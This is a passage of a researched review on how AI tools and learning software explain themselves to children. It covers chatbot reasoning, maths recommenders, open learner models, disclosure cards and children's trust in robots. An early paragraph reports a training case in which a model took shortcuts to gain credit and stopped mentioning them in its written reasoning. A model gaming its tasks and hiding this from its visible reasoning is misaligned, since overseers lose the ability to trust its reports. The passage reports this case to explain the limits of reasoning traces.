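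The bear model's word choices are easy to explain accurately. It wrote "fish" because "fish" had one of the six tallies after "the" and the die showed a 6. If someone asked a chatbot why a dinosaur in its story saw a fish, it might reply that dinosaurs often lived near water. That is a sensible claim about dinosaurs, but it may have had nothing to do with why the chatbot chose the word.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model calculates its answer from text that includes the written steps, so they can influence it. But the steps can still leave out something important. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a Google model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here is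 a way of getting credit for a task without doing it properly. The model's reasoning openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which could be mistaken for an improvement, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

That was an error in one training run, so the higher figure doesn't apply to chatbots in general. Google uses the case to explain why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. In a children's tool, an explanation can likewise become more reassuring while the behaviour behind it stays the same or gets worse, and a child who sees only the explanation can't tell.

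### What children make of a chatbot's explanations

Children can trust such explanations too easily. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Jaemarie Solyst and colleagues in which middle-school children trusted ChatGPT's steps for a multiplication because the steps looked logical, although the answer was wrong. To help children notice errors, Dangol and colleagues built AI Puzzlers, a web game based on the coloured grid puzzles from their work on children's ideas about AI reasoning.

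A child first solves a puzzle, then asks OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve it, and can press another button for a child-friendly explanation of how the AI reached its answer. The AI's grid and explanation appear side by side. In another mode, the child types hints and watches the answer change. Twenty-one children aged 6 to 11 played in small groups at a summer camp, in two 90-minute sessions, with two adults in each group.

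At first the children expected the AI to do well, because they found the puzzles easy. When it failed, they laughed, and some began to compare what it had written with what it had drawn. One of its explanations described a pattern of white alternating with other colours. Juno, aged 7, objected that the grid was "just red, red, red", and Hana, aged 8, said, "It's like someone who is not listening."

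Other explanations were harder to judge. One described a teal frame with white corners. Finn, aged 10, thought the explanation was right but the AI had drawn it wrongly. Noa, aged 11, saw that the explanation contradicted itself, since the corners of a teal frame would have to be teal. In another group, the explanation vaguely described colours "changing in a specific way", and 10-year-old Ren said, "Well it is explaining, but I didn't understand it."

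Dangol and colleagues conclude that children can examine an AI's reasoning critically when they can compare text with pictures. Their study supports this under favourable conditions. The children had already solved the puzzle, so they knew the answer was wrong before they read the explanation. The mistake was visible at a glance, and even children who couldn't yet read well spotted it. The children were also used to discussing technology with adults. A child who asks a chatbot for help with homework has none of these advantages, and usually asks because they don't know the answer. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the children became more careful elsewhere.

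The comparison also has a limit. Hana and Juno could reject an explanation because it didn't match the grid, but if it had matched, they still wouldn't have known whether it described how the model arrived at the grid. The researchers would like future systems to draw flowcharts or animated characters that walk children through the AI's reasoning. This calls for caution for the same reason, because a flowchart generated by a language model is just another explanation, in a format that children may find even more convincing.

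The children learned more from experiments. When GPT-4o's second attempt at a puzzle was better than its first, Finn suggested that "AI is learning". The group predicted a further improvement, asked again and got a worse answer. Juno pressed the button repeatedly and pointed out that the result changed every time, and Hana concluded that "AI just keeps guessing". "Guessing" goes too far, because the chance in the model's answers is weighted, but the children had found that chance without asking the model how it works. In the second session, one group changed their hints step by step, from a pattern of colours and grey to a list of every colour they wanted. By the time 9-year-old Ivy announced, "I am so done with you, AI," they had got close to the solution.

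The game depends on an AI that fails, which has become a problem because the best systems now solve far harder versions of its puzzles. University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) describes chatbots as nearly always failing to solve the puzzles or explain their solutions correctly. Dangol and colleagues expected models to improve and proposed including both older and newer ones so that children could compare them. With a newer model, children would more often see a correct grid next to a plausible explanation, and laughing at the mistakes would no longer be enough. They could still repeat the request, change one colour in the example and predict what the model will do, which tests the explanation as well as the answer.

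## What do pupils gain when learning software explains its recommendations?

A chatbot's account of its own answer is hard to check, but a program that picks a pupil's next maths exercise may need only a few small calculations, which its designers can describe fairly accurately. Pupils use the program to practise maths, though, and may not care how it works. Researchers have mostly studied whether explanations make pupils trust the recommendations, follow them or learn more from them. They have seldom tested whether pupils understand the explanations. Most participants in these studies were teenagers.

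### One recommendation, step by step

Wiski is a Belgian website with more than 1,000 multiple-choice maths exercises for secondary pupils. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022) describe adding a recommender, a program that selects items to suit each user. It rates every pupil and exercise using a system that Arpad Elo introduced for chess players. A higher rating means a stronger pupil or a harder exercise. When a pupil solves an exercise, the pupil's rating rises and the exercise's rating falls, and the opposite happens when the pupil gets it wrong.

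Suppose a 14-year-old has a rating of 1500. The program adds 50, because the designers wanted exercises slightly above the pupil's level, and picks the seven exercises with ratings closest to 1550. It then estimates how many attempts the pupil would need for each. To do this, it finds up to 40 pupils who have solved the exercise and who needed about as many attempts as this pupil on earlier exercises, and takes a weighted average of their attempts.

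Say that three such pupils solved exercise B in one, one and two attempts, and that their similarity to the 14-year-old is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the program uses the similarities as weights, the calculation is:

estimated attempts = (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25

With invented figures for the other six exercises, the list might look like this:

| Exercise | Rating | Estimated attempts | Recommended? |
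|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1530 | 1.8 | no |
| B | 1538 | 1.25 | first |
| C | 1545 | 2.4 | no |
| D | 1551 | 1.6 | third |
| E | 1556 | 3.1 | no |
| F | 1562 | 1.4 | second |
| G | 1570 | 2.0 | no |

For exercise B, the pupil reads that Wiski estimates that their level matches the exercise's. A second sentence gives a prediction of "1 or 2 attempts", based on the pupil's own results and those of their peers. Below it, a bar chart shows how many attempts similar pupils needed.

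This explanation is mostly faithful to the calculation, since it includes both the pupil's level and the similar pupils. The word "matches" is slightly wrong, because the program is set to aim 50 points higher. The explanation also leaves out that each pupil has a single rating for all of maths, so a pupil who is good at algebra and poor at geometry may get unsuitable exercises in both.

### Real explanations and empty ones

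Ooge and colleagues tested the explanation with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. Twelve pupils saw the real explanation. Twelve saw only the sentence "Exercise X is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated", and 13 saw the recommendations without any reason. Each pupil solved five exercises, saw their group's version of the screen after each one, and then filled in a questionnaire with a seven-point scale.

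The sentence about the algorithm is a placebo explanation because it is worded like a reason but would be equally true of any exercise the program picked. Without the placebo group, any advantage of the real explanation could have come simply from showing pupils a sentence, which may make a website look more considerate. If pupils respond better to the real explanation than to the placebo, the content of the real explanation is probably the reason.

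Pupils with real explanations found the site more transparent than either of the other groups did. They also scored higher on a combined measure of trust. A randomly chosen pupil from the real group would have a higher combined score than one from the placebo group about 77% of the time. But when pupils were asked directly whether they trusted Wiski's recommendations, the real explanations made no significant difference.

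The result for the combined "trust" score partly reflects how the score is calculated. It averages pupils' beliefs about the site (whether it is competent, well-meaning and honest), their intention to return, and how transparent they find it. An explanation that makes the site seem more transparent therefore raises the score even if nothing else changes. The beliefs did improve when analysed separately (p = 0.038 against no explanation and p = 0.030 against the placebo), but this is weak evidence because the study had so few pupils and made 16 such comparisons.

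After each exercise, pupils could choose one of three recommended exercises or return to the full list. Pupils who saw no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those who saw real explanations (p = 0.007) and fewer than those who saw a placebo, a sentence that gave no real reason (p = 0.039). Because the placebo also increased acceptance, a rise in accepted recommendations doesn't show that pupils found the reasons useful.

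Most pupils in the placebo group noticed that their one-sentence explanation gave them no information, which Ooge and colleagues found encouraging. One pupil, though, wrote that according to Wiski, the algorithm had recommended the exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm". Two pupils who had seen no explanation seemed to believe they had seen one.

None of these measures tests whether pupils understood the recommendations, because they never had to say how Wiski chose an exercise. A pupil could trust the site completely and still believe that a teacher picks each exercise by hand. One pupil in the group without explanations thought the recommendations depended on how pupils had rated their own maths ability in the opening questionnaire.

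More trust isn't always an improvement. If an older brother has done the last ten exercises on a pupil's account, Wiski's rating of the pupil is wrong, and the pupil should doubt the next recommendation. A test of understanding could include such faulty recommendations and check whether the explanation helps pupils notice them. It could also ask pupils to predict what Wiski will recommend after three wrong answers.

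### Letting pupils change their own rating

In a second experiment, pupils could correct the program. Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, recruited 76 pupils aged 12 to 17 and analysed the answers of 71. This version of Wiski used the ratings to calculate the chance that a pupil would answer correctly:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((exercise rating − pupil rating) ÷ 400))

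The later version of the website then chose the two exercises for which the pupil's chance of success was closest to 70%. For a pupil rated 1500, that means an exercise rated about 1353. The earlier version would have aimed for an exercise rated 1550, which by the same formula gives this pupil only a 43% chance. The two versions could therefore describe quite different exercises as suited to the pupil's level.

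After each answer, the pupil's rating changed by 160 × (result − chance), where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the chance of a correct answer was 70%, answering correctly raised the rating by 48 points and answering wrongly lowered it by 112.

One group of pupils could not adjust their rating themselves. A second group could use a slider after every two exercises to raise or lower their rating by up to 10%. For a pupil rated 1500, that is up to 150 points, slightly more than three correct answers would earn. A third group had the slider and a line chart showing how the exercises and their own adjustments had changed their level.

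The slider alone did not significantly change pupils' trust. When asked directly about trust, pupils who also saw the chart averaged 0.78 points higher on the seven-point scale than either of the other groups. Their perceived transparency was 1.04 points higher than that of pupils without any control and 0.74 points higher than that of pupils with only the slider.

The chart showed how the program tracked the pupil's level, but not why it had picked a particular exercise. Ooge and colleagues call this an indirect explanation. The extra trust may also have a simpler cause. Most pupils' ratings rose during the experiment, so the chart mostly showed improvement, and Ooge and colleagues suggest that this made the site seem more benevolent. One pupil who had not seen the chart thought it would be "pretty handy to see how bad you are at maths", but a longer study would be needed to find out how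 trust changes when ratings fall.

Pupils used the slider sensibly, often raising their level after a good series of exercises and rarely after a bad one. Those who had the slider also wrote more about whether the exercises suited them, and some questioned whether a program could judge this as well as a teacher. However, the study provides no evidence that they learned more maths. Ratings rose by an average of 58 points without control, 101 with the slider and 135 with the slider and chart, but some of the increase in the slider groups came from pupils moving the slider. Without those adjustments, the increases in these two groups were not significantly larger than in the group without control.

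### "Why this exercise?" and "What if I solve it?"

Wiski's original explanation is a why explanation, which states the reasons for a recommendation. On a site like this, a what-if explanation can show how the pupil's level would change if they solved the next three exercises correctly. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds over four small design studies.

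In one of these studies, six pupils in grades 8 to 11 (about 13 to 17 years old) tried a display that contained both. The why explanation showed each topic as a line, with its exercises as dots in order of difficulty. A label marked the pupil's level, and the recommended exercises stood out close to it. All six pupils found the dots unclear at first, and many didn't read the accompanying text carefully until the researchers asked them to. One of them said there was too much text.

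Five of the six pupils understood that the recommendations depended on their level and earlier results. The sixth, an eighth-grader, took the dots for other pupils and thought the program was comparing their levels with the eighth-grader's own. This was a sensible guess, since the 2022 version of Wiski did use similar pupils, but it was wrong for this display. Despite misunderstanding the why explanation, this pupil was the only one to say that knowing the reason for an exercise made them keener to solve it.

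Seven teachers and education specialists also doubted that pupils needed these reasons. One said, "Students just want to know which exercises they should solve." They thought the display would be more useful to teachers, who could use it to monitor pupils, find badly designed exercises and explain to parents why children in the same class had different work.

The researchers dropped the "why" explanation and developed the "what-if" explanation, which both pupils and teachers had described as motivating. In the next version, pupils chose a difficulty with a slider and immediately saw how far their level would rise if they solved the whole series correctly. Six seventh-graders (about 12 or 13 years old) tried it, and five liked this design best. One pupil had assumed that finishing a series would always raise them by a whole level, but saw from the display that it wouldn't.

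Another version replaced the what-if display with encouraging sentences, such as "I believe in you!" The program picked one at random from a short list for the chosen difficulty. Four of the six pupils found the sentences motivating, and one chose harder exercises because of them. The sentences don't explain how the program works, and their wording suggests a person with hopes for the pupil. If the only aim is to make pupils try harder, such sentences may work as well as an explanation.

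Nobody measured the pupils' motivation over time, so the finding is based on what 12 pupils did and said in short sessions. A similar study in the United States suggests that a what-if explanation can also discourage pupils. Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2024), in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, interviewed six middle-school pupils (roughly 11 to 14 years old) about a mock-up of an app for practising equations. A bar for each skill showed the estimated probability that the pupil had mastered it, and 95% counted as mastery. Before choosing a problem, pupils could see how the bars would change in the worst, best and usual cases.

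Four of the six pupils often chose skills to avoid a predicted drop in mastery. One said that a predicted decrease would make them "never select that [skill] again". Several also liked skills they had almost mastered, because the bar would soon be full. These pupils understood the display well enough to act on it, but it drew some of them away from the skills they most needed to practise. When they saw only their current mastery, they had tended to choose the skills they were weakest in.

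The names of the cases also confused some pupils. Two first thought "worst case" meant the topics they were worst at. Another decided the three cases showed their worst, usual and best past performance. The Belgian display avoided both this confusion and the fear of losses by showing only what would happen if everything went well. However, a pupil who regularly falls short of that prediction may stop believing it.

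### Explained quizzes in a Japanese high school

A group at Kyoto University has studied whether explanations affect learning. Its recommender estimates how well a pupil understands each mathematical concept. *What's more important when developing math recommender systems* (Dai, Flanagan and Ogata, 2026) gives the example of a quiz in which a pupil has to draw the region described by an inequality, with a parabola as the region's border. The program estimates the pupil's understanding of "inequality" at 0.28 and of "parabola" at 0.18. From these it calculates a 20% chance of a correct answer and labels the quiz challenging.

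If the pupil asks where the 0.28 came from, the program can show two earlier quizzes on inequalities. The pupil got one wrong, which counts as 0, and solved the other at the second attempt, which counts as 0.5. The program takes a weighted average of the two scores. This explanation is useful to a pupil who wants to object, perhaps because the mistake in the first quiz was only a careless slip.

The readable model is rather inaccurate, however. Dai and colleagues compared it with matrix factorisation, a method that finds hidden factors in pupils' results. They tested each model on results that had not been used to train it. Given one quiz that a pupil solved and one that a pupil failed, the readable model would rate the solved quiz as more likely to be solved about 64% of the time. The best version of the hidden-factor model would do so about 80% of the time, and a combination of the two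 methods reached 69%. But nobody knows what the hidden factors stand for, and the explanation written for that model includes the sentence "Unfortunately, I don't know what exactly they are." Twelve adults with university degrees judged the explanations, so the comparison doesn't show which ones pupils would understand.

*Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) reports a school experiment with an interpretable model. Over a short holiday, 276 first-year pupils at a Japanese high school, generally aged 15 or 16, revised geometry and equations. Their teachers set 20 quizzes and asked them to do ten more from the software's recommendations. Three classes saw the recommendations with a panel showing each pupil's estimated mastery, the difficulty of each quiz and the progress the pupil could expect from solving it, while four saw the same kind of recommendations without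 explanations.

The researchers analysed data from the 158 pupils who had used the recommender and taken both a midterm test and a test after the holiday. The questionnaire results come from only 69 of them.

| Average per pupil | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Change in test position (standard deviations) | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Quizzes answered | 28.1 | 27.1 |
| Recommended quizzes answered | 6.1 | 7.1 |
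| Share of displayed recommendations clicked | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| "I understood why the quizzes were recommended" (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The first row compares each pupil's position among their peers in the two tests. Pupils with explanations moved up by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others, which would be a useful gain from a few lines of text, but the evidence is fragile. The p-value of 0.048 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.10. The midterm, taken two months earlier, covered different topics. Every pupil in a class also received the same version, so a particularly good teacher in one of the three classes that received explanations could account for the difference.

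It is also unclear how the explanations could have helped. Pupils who saw them did not do significantly more quizzes, and on average they answered slightly fewer recommended quizzes. Dai and colleagues suggest that the explanations made pupils more aware of what they did and didn't know, but they did not measure this. Among pupils with lower midterm scores, those who viewed more recommendations tended to improve more. That fits the suggestion, but diligent pupils may both view more recommendations and study harder.

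Whether explanations significantly increased uptake depends on the analysis. *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2022) appears to cover the same experiment as the 2024 analysis, with somewhat different rules for excluding data. In the 2022 analysis, pupils with explanations clicked 26.4% of the recommendations they saw, and those without clicked 15.4%, a significant difference. In the 2024 analysis, the gap was smaller and not significant. The classes given explanations also saw fewer recommendations and clicked on fewer in total. Neither analysis included a placebo group, which matters because an empty sentence also raised uptake in the Wiski experiment.

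Most surprisingly, pupils who saw a reason next to every quiz did not report a significantly better understanding of why they got it than pupils who saw no reasons (last row of the table). The first group may not have read the explanations, or the second group may have made up reasons that satisfied them.

Results were no better in English grammar. In *Construction of an English Grammar Quiz Recommendation System*, Takii, Tanimura and colleagues (2023) used a map of grammar topics to explain recommended quizzes to 349 Japanese high-school pupils (aged roughly 15 to 18) and found little effect on learning.

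### Showing pupils their own record

The Kyoto system's panel of estimated mastery is an open learner model, meaning a learner model that the pupil can see. A why explanation concerns a particular recommendation, but pupils can look at the panel without one in mind and consider whether the software has judged them correctly. Inspectable models only let pupils view the record, while negotiated models also let them challenge it.

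This question has the clearest evidence from primary pupils, although the main experiment is old. In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, Kerly and Bull (2008) tested CALMsystem with 25 British children aged 10 and 11. The children answered multiple-choice questions on six science topics, such as evaporation, and rated their own knowledge of each topic as low, moderate, good or high. The screen showed their ratings next to the system's, with smiley faces to make them easy to compare.

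The system updated its score for a topic after each answer:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × result

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α determines how much the latest answer counts. If α is 0.3 and a child's score is 0.2, one correct answer raises the score to 0.44 and a second to about 0.61. Scores below 0.25 count as low and those between 0.5 and 0.75 as good, so two correct answers take this child from low to good. A child can easily check such a rule by answering two questions and watching the face change.

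About half the children could only inspect the record. The others could also discuss it with a chatbot, which pointed out disagreements, gave reasons and offered further questions. In one conversation, the chatbot said a child's rating for evaporation was low because the child had got three out of four questions wrong. The child asked for more questions and got two right, and the system changed its rating to good. This is a better use of an explanation than anything in the Wiski experiments, because the child learned the reason for the rating and was then able to change it.

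Kerly and Bull counted how many levels apart the child's and the system's ratings were on each of the six topics and added up the differences, for a maximum of 18. The average total fell from 5.4 to 2.0 after two sessions totalling two hours. It fell by 4.8 for children with the chatbot and by 2.1 for those without it, even though those without it answered more questions, 51 on average compared with 35.

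The measure shows only that the children's ratings and the system's were closer, though Kerly and Bull interpret this as better self-assessment. The first option in the chatbot's menu was to change one's own rating to match the system's, and a child who chose it every time would have got a perfect result without thinking about science. A separate test, marked by a teacher, would show whether the children had become better at judging their own knowledge or had just accepted the system's ratings. It would also help to know how often they got the system to change its rating and how often they changed their own.

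Children as young as 7 have used a simple version of such displays, but *Reactions to inspectable learner models* (Abu Issa, Bull and colleagues, 2005) describes the children's reactions and not effects on learning. According to *Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model*, few classroom experiments have tested whether an open learner model helps pupils learn the subject itself.

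### AI tutors and automatic marks

Newer tutoring software writes its own hints and questions, so it explains much more than Wiski does. Nearly all of its explanations are about maths, though, rather than its own decisions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK secondary schools in which an AI model called LearnLM drafted messages to pupils and human tutors checked them. After help from the supervised AI, pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap.

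The tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of the AI's drafts, often to change the pace or respond better to a pupil's feelings. They could see when a draft moved on too soon, but a pupil working alone with the AI would see only the message. A pupil may understand a hint about fractions and still not know why the AI is moving them on to the next topic. The trial measured whether the tutoring worked, not whether pupils could tell when to question it.

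Automatic marking makes this gap more serious. Suppose a program gives a 12-year-old's story six out of ten and adds, "Use more varied sentences." That could be excellent advice even if the mark depended mostly on length. The pupil could check by varying the sentences, keeping the length the same and resubmitting the story. Researchers could run this test with a whole class, giving some pupils the real comment and others a placebo such as "The program calculated this mark", to see whether the real comment helps pupils predict the new mark. As of December 2026, no study seems to have tried this with school pupils.

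## What should a tool tell children about itself?

An explanation of the mark a program gives a child's story covers only that decision. A child may also need facts that apply to every decision, such as who made the program, whose stories it was trained on and who can read what the child writes. Long and Magerko advised designers to disclose facts of this kind, namely their intentions, funding and data sources. Designers still have to decide which of these facts a child can use and where to put them, and they can't assume that the child will read them.

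### Four ways to describe a tool

Issa and Romeike, in *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, propose four kinds of explanatory material for educational software. They draw on European ethics guidelines, a German roadmap for AI standards and a framework for AI literacy. A hypothetical reading tutor shows what each kind would contain. A nine-year-old reads a story aloud to a tablet, and the program marks misread words and picks the next story.

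The AI fundamentals are very short lessons on the techniques the tool uses, each linked to the point where the tool uses that technique. A general lesson on AI would not replace them. The tutor, for example, would need a short lesson on speech recognition that the child could open from a marked word.

The glass-box system map divides the tool into parts and shows how each contributes to the result, including the parts that use no AI.

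| Part of the tutor | What it does | Uses AI? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Records the child's voice | no | It also records the next table |
| Speech recogniser | Turns the sound into words | yes | It turns "house" into "horse" |
| Word checker | Compares these words with the story | no | It marks "house" as misread |
| Story picker | Chooses an easier or harder story | no | It picks a story that is too easy |

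With this map, a child can trace an easy story back to a word the recogniser got wrong. But the child can't see how the recogniser works, so this glass box shows much less than Peelle's, where pupils could read the whole program.

The overview of the data's life cycle shows what happens to the user's data in the tool, distinguishes training data from live data, and gives the accuracy of each AI part. For the tutor, it would explain that the recogniser was trained on other children's recordings and that today's reading doesn't change it. If the company later trains a new version on today's recording, the overview has to include that.

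Finally, ethics cards summarise the tool's purpose, abilities, limits, privacy rules and lines of responsibility, along with what users should do themselves.

A nine-year-old doesn't need all of this. Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin's Transparency Index framework sets different transparency requirements for different groups. They developed it with educators, educational technology experts and AI practitioners. A teacher choosing the tutor might want the recogniser's error rate for each accent, while the child needs to know what to do when a mark is wrong.

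### Eighteen students and a writing tool

Issa and Romeike tried their materials in a university course on digital and AI literacy. About 200 undergraduates took the course and used PapagAI, a tool that comments on reflective writing, including its clarity, depth and emotional tone. The survey included only 18 people.

After the students had used the tool and the materials, the share who worried that AI could limit or misdirect people's autonomy fell from 60% to 38.9%, and fear of talking to an AI system without realising it fell from 65.1% to 41.1%. But fear of privacy violations rose from 60% to 75%, and fear that AI would reinforce stereotypes rose from 53.7% to 61.1%. Issa and Romeike suggest that the materials made real risks more visible. That may be right, but almost any result would favour the materials if a fall in worry counts as trust and a rise counts as awareness.

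The trial had no control group, and the students were taking a course on AI at the time. The published questions cover attitudes to AI in general, so they can't show whether anyone understood PapagAI better. Some of the "before" figures can't come from 18 people (no group of 18 or fewer can produce 64.1%, for example), so the two surveys probably had different respondents. Issa and Romeike present the trial mainly to illustrate their framework, and it provides no evidence about children.

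### A card for a nine-year-old

A limitations card for the reading tutor could look like this. The company and all the details are invented.

> **About your reading tutor**
>
> This is a computer program. It can't feel proud of you or cross with you. A company called Paper Boat made it to help you practise reading aloud, and your school pays for it. The program learned from recordings of other children reading, and most of them came from London. Sometimes it marks a word wrong when you read it right. This happens more in noisy rooms and with accents it hasn't learned. It can't tell if you understood the story. It keeps your voice recordings for 30 days, and your teacher can listen to them and delete them. If you think the program made a mistake, you can press the hand, and your teacher will check.

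The card avoids "I" because the word could suggest a person behind the screen. It also names particular faults, because "AI can make mistakes" is true of every AI tool and helps a child about as little as the placebo explanation on the Belgian maths website. To write the line about accents, the company would first have to test the recogniser on children with different accents, and this testing may be the most useful effect of having to write a card.

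A designer could test the card by asking a child, "You read 'house' correctly and the tutor marked it wrong. What might have happened, and what can you do?" A child who answers only that computers make mistakes has learned little from the card.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

The card's opening line has the best evidence. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested such statements on 144 children aged 8 and 9 from six Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports, told a story and danced.

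The robot, Nao, said the same things to every child, but an experimenter sitting beside it interrupted 14 times. Half the children heard remarks about the topic, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons and witches. The other half heard about what the robot lacked. For example, when Nao asked about a child's favourite colour, the experimenter explained that "robots don't have favorite things". Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way and pointed out that it carried on anyway.

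The children then answered questions on a five-point scale:

| Average rating | Heard other remarks | Heard what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| It is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It can think, choose and feel | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| It is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I trust it | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to it | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference except the one in closeness was statistically significant. The largest difference is the easiest to explain, because the children rated statements such as "Nao can think for itself" minutes after an adult had told them it couldn't, and some may have remembered the right answer.

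The children's trust in the robot fell even though the experimenter never called it dishonest. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the children may have believed less in its goodwill, or felt that it had not told them about its limits. One of the four trust questions asked whether Nao could keep a secret. A lower score on that question would be an improvement for a toy that stores recordings, because what a child tells it may not stay private.

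Earlier studies had found that showing children how a robot worked, or introducing it as a machine instead of a friend, made little difference. Van Straten and colleagues think this was because those researchers described what robots are made of and how they work, not which mental abilities they lack. How much children are told may also matter, and a card that a child sees once is more like a short introduction than like 14 remarks from an adult.

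Even in the open version of the experiment, the experimenter told children that the computer inside Nao determined what it did, although an assistant in the room was controlling it. *The wizard and I* (2022), a later experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, tested the effects of being open about such remote control. Children who knew about it thought the robot was less independent and less human-like, but they trusted it just as much and felt just as close to it.

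In *Transparent robots* (2023), another Amsterdam experiment, the robot itself told children that it was a machine and which human abilities it lacked. The 2020 team had avoided this, partly because a robot that explains its own limits seems self-aware. Among 276 children aged 8 to 10, trust in the robot and closeness to it both fell.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 experiment exactly. Trust fell in two of the three experiments and closeness in one, but both the speaker and the message varied, so it isn't clear which explains the different results. In the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots* (2021), van Straten argued that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limitations, so designers needn't deceive them. The 2023 result makes this less certain, although children can feel less close to a robot and still like it.

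Descriptions of a robot's mind also affect what children trust it with. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged 6 to 9 robots that looked identical but were described as having different abilities. Children trusted a robot that could think and perceive over one with social and emotional abilities on factual matters, but not on social ones. They began to evaluate the robots differently between the ages of 7 and 8, so a nine-year-old may get more from the card's opening line than a six-year-old.

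### Where Alexa gets its answers

Older pupils have had much longer explanations. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) describes teaching 47 students aged 11 to 18 to program Alexa over five sessions of two and a half hours. Afterwards they rated Alexa as more intelligent (6.0 on a seven-point scale, up from 5.6) and felt closer to it (3.5, up from 3.0). Their ratings of its trustworthiness didn't change significantly. Students who found Alexa friendlier also tended to find it more trustworthy, though friendliness is a poor basis for judging whether its answers are correct.

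*Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) examined trust in more detail through a later workshop. Its first survey included 27 children (average age 14) and 19 parents, mostly from the United States and Indonesia. Participants programmed Alexa on the first day and discussed technology's effects on society on the second. After the programming, about a quarter of the written answers described a change in trust, and the most common reason was learning where such assistants get their information.

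The children seem to have cared more about integrity, and the parents more about competence. When children explained a change in trust, 47% of their answers concerned integrity and 13% competence, compared with 8% and 54% for parents. These percentages come from very few people, but they suggest that a card for children should cover the maker's motives and honesty as well as the error rate.

After the workshop, participants who had never learned about AI came to think that assistants gave correct information more often, while those from Western, industrialised countries came to see Alexa as less competent. The researchers left open how much trust would have been appropriate, so neither change counts as a success or a failure. In another course, on social robots, pupils aged 9 to 12 who took a module on the robots' impact on society generally trusted the robot less afterwards, according to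 *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022).

### Chatbots that care and toys with birthdays

Many current products give children the opposite message to the one the Dutch experimenter gave. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three soft toys that run on language models. One toy said its birthday was 28 August. When a toy said its favourite number was seven, the children squealed and one hugged it.

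The toys gave more accurate answers about their physical limits. When one said it couldn't draw, a boy wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note. Children may take in a limit more easily when it answers their own question than when it is printed on a card. The toys were worst at showing whether they were listening. One girl shook hers and asked, "Are you awake now?" A light that comes on whenever the microphone does would have shown her and everyone else in the room when the toy could hear them.

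Teenagers seem to prefer a chatbot that claims to care. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 to read two conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot says it cares and will always be there to listen. In the "transparent" one, it mentions that AI has no feelings and gives similar advice in a more neutral tone.

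Of the young people who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and the rest liked both equally. Parents also tended to prefer the relational chatbot, but 28.8% chose the transparent one. On five-point scales, the young people trusted the relational chatbot more (3.95 against 3.64) and felt emotionally closer to it (3.62 against 2.83).

This doesn't show that they disliked the disclosure. Only one sentence in the transparent conversation says that AI has no feelings. Much of the rest reads like a leaflet, with remarks about what research shows and how "many students" feel. A third version, as warm as the relational chatbot but with the same disclosure, would show whether the disclosure or the colder tone put readers off. The participants also only read the conversations, rather than using the chatbots themselves.

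Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful because their helpfulness ratings didn't differ significantly (4.29 against 3.88, p = .082). But that gap is larger than the gap in trust, so the transparent style may well have seemed less helpful too.

Young people's preferences are a poor guide to what a chatbot should tell them about itself. Those who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. The study can't establish causation, but the children who most like hearing that a chatbot cares may be the ones most likely to come to depend on it.

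Children's designs suggest that they value openness more as they get older. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged about 7 to 18 build chatbots and set several traits on a scale from 1 to 3. A highly "transparent" chatbot stated its scope, sources and uncertainty without being asked, while a highly "confident" one gave answers without hedging.

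| Age of builders | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The oldest group set confidence significantly lower and transparency significantly higher than the younger groups did. The three groups attended different courses, so age may not be the only reason. Still, a tutor that shows uncertainty may seem worse to a nine-year-old than one that always sounds sure.

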